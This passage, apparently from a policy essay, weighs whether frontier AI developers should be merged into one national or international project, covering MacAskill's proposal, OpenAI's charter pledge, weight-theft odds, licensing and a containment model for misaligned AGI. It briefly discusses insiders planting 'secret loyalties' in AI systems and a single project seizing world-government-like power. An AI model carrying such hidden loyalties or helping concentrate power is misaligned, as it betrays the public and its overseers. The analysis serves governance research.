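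In MacAskill's version, the founding countries would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they supply parts of the chip industry. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries.

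The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. Members would ban frontier training outside it. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch to shut them down. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the equity. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

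The number of projects would depend on how many companies get contracts. With one contractor, the member countries would have one frontier project. With three, the companies might still compete, but the governments could set their pace.

MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down when necessary. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. It would also be extremely expensive. He expects the largest ordinary run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Epoch's median projection for the largest cluster is much lower, at $200 billion.

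Intelsat is good evidence that governments can share control of a valuable new technology while one of them keeps most of the power. It is weaker evidence that they could do so with AGI, which has more important military uses. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI chips than it did for satellites, so the allies would have more bargaining power this time.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

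OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

The promise still seems to stand. The charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026. A September newsletter article by Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, notes that the charter's definition of AGI hadn't changed. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the charter as a description of the principles it would follow.

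However, OpenAI has given the promise less prominence. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. But he didn't withdraw the charter, so Desmarais (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. But he warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence, which is an argument against merging with a rival.

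Even if the promise stands, OpenAI could easily avoid it. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. It could also claim to have reached AGI first and argue that no other project could meet the charter's condition. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally thought AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches.

### What a merger could gain

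Merged firms would have no reason to race each other, and in most of the race models fewer teams mean less risk. The firms could also pool their computing power. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers together were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the company would take about 14 months to reach that total. A merged project could use some of this head start to test its models or to pause.

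A merger would also stop firms from paying for the same research several times. Suppose three firms each spend $9 billion a year on capabilities and $1 billion on safety. If they merged and developed capabilities no faster than one of them had before, they could spend $9 billion a year on capabilities and $21 billion on safety, up from a combined $3 billion. But the merged firm would not have to spend the savings on safety, and a government that merged the firms to beat China might prefer to develop capabilities faster.

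Having fewer projects could also improve security. If three firms each have an independent 20% chance per year of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 49%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same level of security. The least secure firm matters most because a thief needs to steal from only one of them.

A treaty between the United States and China would be easier to verify if each country had only one project. Inspectors would have two organisations to watch instead of eight or ten, though each would be much larger. Having fewer projects would help less with reaching an agreement, because each government can already bind its own firms by law.

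### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson think these gains are smaller than they look, and that reducing the number of projects could lead to an extreme concentration of power. They consider either merging all Western projects, by which they mostly mean American ones, or closing all but the leading one.

A single project would have more resources than any existing company, and fewer outsiders would be able to check its work. Today, engineers at rival companies have the skill and the motive to expose a dangerous model. They could also help detect secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or some other small group. If the only engineers with that skill worked for the project, a few insiders could more easily install such loyalties unnoticed.

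A single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems. Companies release powerful models partly because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself and sell weaker ones at a high price, so everyone else would have less access to AI and less power relative to the project.

A single project would probably also be closer to the government, partly because a president has time to deal with one project but not with six. Hadshar and Davidson worry that this would make it easier for a small group to seize power permanently. A government could try to prevent this by limiting the project's political activity or by letting many companies sell its models. But a project that had become powerful enough could ignore these policies more easily than it could get rid of competitors.

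The argument becomes stronger if AGI quickly improves itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could then gain such a large advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. A company is less likely to get that far than a national project, because its government could take it over first, while a national project has no such authority above it. The main argument for an international project over a national one is that the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian.

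### Racing, China and security

Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce racing much. Teams within one project could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate firms down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because firms examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which would allow it to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps faster than the United States could. Bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to delay it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult, even with a large lead, if politicians had created the project to beat China.

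Merging projects leaves fewer security systems to break into, but it also makes the remaining project a more attractive target. That project might also employ more people than the separate firms combined, giving spies more ways in. In the example with three firms, the merger helps as long as the single project's annual chance of theft stays below 49%. The government could instead protect all three firms. If that cut the chance to 5% each, the chance of theft from at least one firm would be 14%, which is better than one project at 20%.

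Hadshar and Davidson think nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain competing firms, or if China would not speed up much in response to a merger. They think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well the arrangement is run.

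One objection to keeping several projects is that its supporters are too optimistic about regulation. American regulation of the race has been weak so far, but a merger would put the same government in charge of the only project. A government that can't regulate six firms competently may also run a single project badly.

How much to worry about concentrated power also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. For someone who puts it at 50%, whether anyone controls AGI matters more than who does. That person could reasonably accept a dangerous monopoly in return for a slower and more careful project, though a merger that made China race harder would defeat the purpose.

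Reducing the number of projects from six to two might be better than reducing it to one. An agreement between two projects involves one relationship, compared with 15 among six, and each project would still have a competitor that could expose its mistakes. But this would make the leader much safer only if the two were unequal, since two evenly matched rivals still have a strong incentive to race.

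### More chances to get it right, or wrong

Having several projects makes it more likely that at least one builds a well-aligned AGI, but also that at least one builds a misaligned AGI. Which effect matters more depends on whether aligned systems can contain a misaligned one.

Suppose each project independently has an 80% chance of building an aligned AGI. Suppose also that a catastrophe occurs if every AGI is misaligned, or if only some are misaligned and the aligned ones fail to contain them. The last column of the table shows how likely containment must be for several projects to be as safe as one.

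| Projects | At least one aligned | At least one misaligned | Chance of containment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 60% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% | 73% |

With two projects, the required chance of containment is 50%, however likely each project is to succeed. The second project can help only if it succeeds and the first fails, but it can hurt only if it fails and the first succeeds. These two cases are equally likely. With more than two projects, containment must be more reliable if each project is more likely than not to succeed, because a new project is then more likely to add the first misaligned AGI than the first aligned one.

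Optimists about having several projects think one responsible developer could do a lot of good before any AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by publishing a reliable alignment method or convincing evidence that the usual methods fail. Pessimists reply that companies protect their best ideas from competitors, and that destroying things is usually easier than defending them. An aligned AGI that arrives three months before a misaligned one might not have time to build adequate defences.

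The projects' results wouldn't really be independent. If they would all succeed or fail together, having more projects makes no difference in this model. The argument for several projects is therefore strongest when they take different approaches to alignment.

### Government orders, market mergers and licences

These ways of limiting the field differ in how they affect the number of projects and the leader's lead. In the invented example used earlier, A and B are tied, C is four months behind, D seven and E 12. Suppose all five are American, and add a foreign developer, F, nine months behind. The table assumes that a merger doesn't change anyone's speed.

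| Change | Projects | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | none |
| The US government merges A to E | 2 | 9 months |
| A buys B, or B steps aside to assist A | 5 | 4 months |
| D buys E | 5 | none |
| Licences keep out newcomers | 6 | none |
| D and E can't afford a licence | 4 | none |
| All the governments involved form one project | 1 | no runner-up |

A government can choose a merger that creates a large lead, but that government would also get the most power over the result. It may be unable to merge foreign firms, in which case the race between countries would continue.

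The market is more likely to remove firms that can't pay for the next training run, as it did when larger companies absorbed the teams of Inflection and Adept. Such mergers reduce the number of firms without giving the leader more time. They could make the race closer if two weaker firms together had enough compute to catch up. Market pressure also needn't leave only one project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

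A leader that is far ahead could become too powerful even without merging with another firm. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. This would limit its lead but not remove it. If the leader's compute tripled each year, it would take about two years to build a tenfold gap, or less if training methods also improved. The leader could still have several months for safety work.

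### Licences and the firms they protect

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, calls for licences along with independent safety testing and legal power to halt dangerous work. If anyone who passes the tests can get a licence, the number of projects needn't fall. Fixing the number of licences would limit the number of projects, but would also make existing licences very valuable.

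Even an open system could protect established companies, and David Sacks says Amodei's proposed law would do so. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If a licence required evaluation on that scale, the evaluation would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.5% of what Anthropic spends on compute, but a sixth of the $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop has raised.

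The burden would be much lighter if only near-frontier training needed a licence. A firm may need a $20 billion cluster to train near the frontier in 2030, and $200 million is 1% of that. The cost of compute would keep out far more firms than the licence would. Licensing could still help an agreement among the leaders, because they would have less reason to fear a newcomer that hadn't signed.

Some people in the industry suspect that officials want to limit the field for political reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" working closely with the government, and that he shouldn't fund AI startups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), a partisan opinion column, repeats his account, which is only his version of the meetings and partly a paraphrase. If limiting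 the field was ever the policy, it failed, because investors have since funded dozens of neolabs.

### Could the leaders merge?

OpenAI and Anthropic would be the most important pair to merge, because they are roughly tied for the lead, but they are unlikely partners. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes a bitter rivalry between them, and personal hostility may make a merger less likely than its financial benefits would lead us to expect.

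A merger of the two leaders would also face large legal obstacles. Consumers have already sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), and competition authorities would find far more to object to in a merger. OpenAI's non-profit parent would have to approve any sale of the company's material assets. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the non-profit must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

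A serious accident could make governments willing to override these obstacles. If they suddenly decided to merge the projects, they might have only weeks to settle who would control the merged project. MacAskill has therefore already drafted a treaty for an international project, though he expects many of its details to be wrong.
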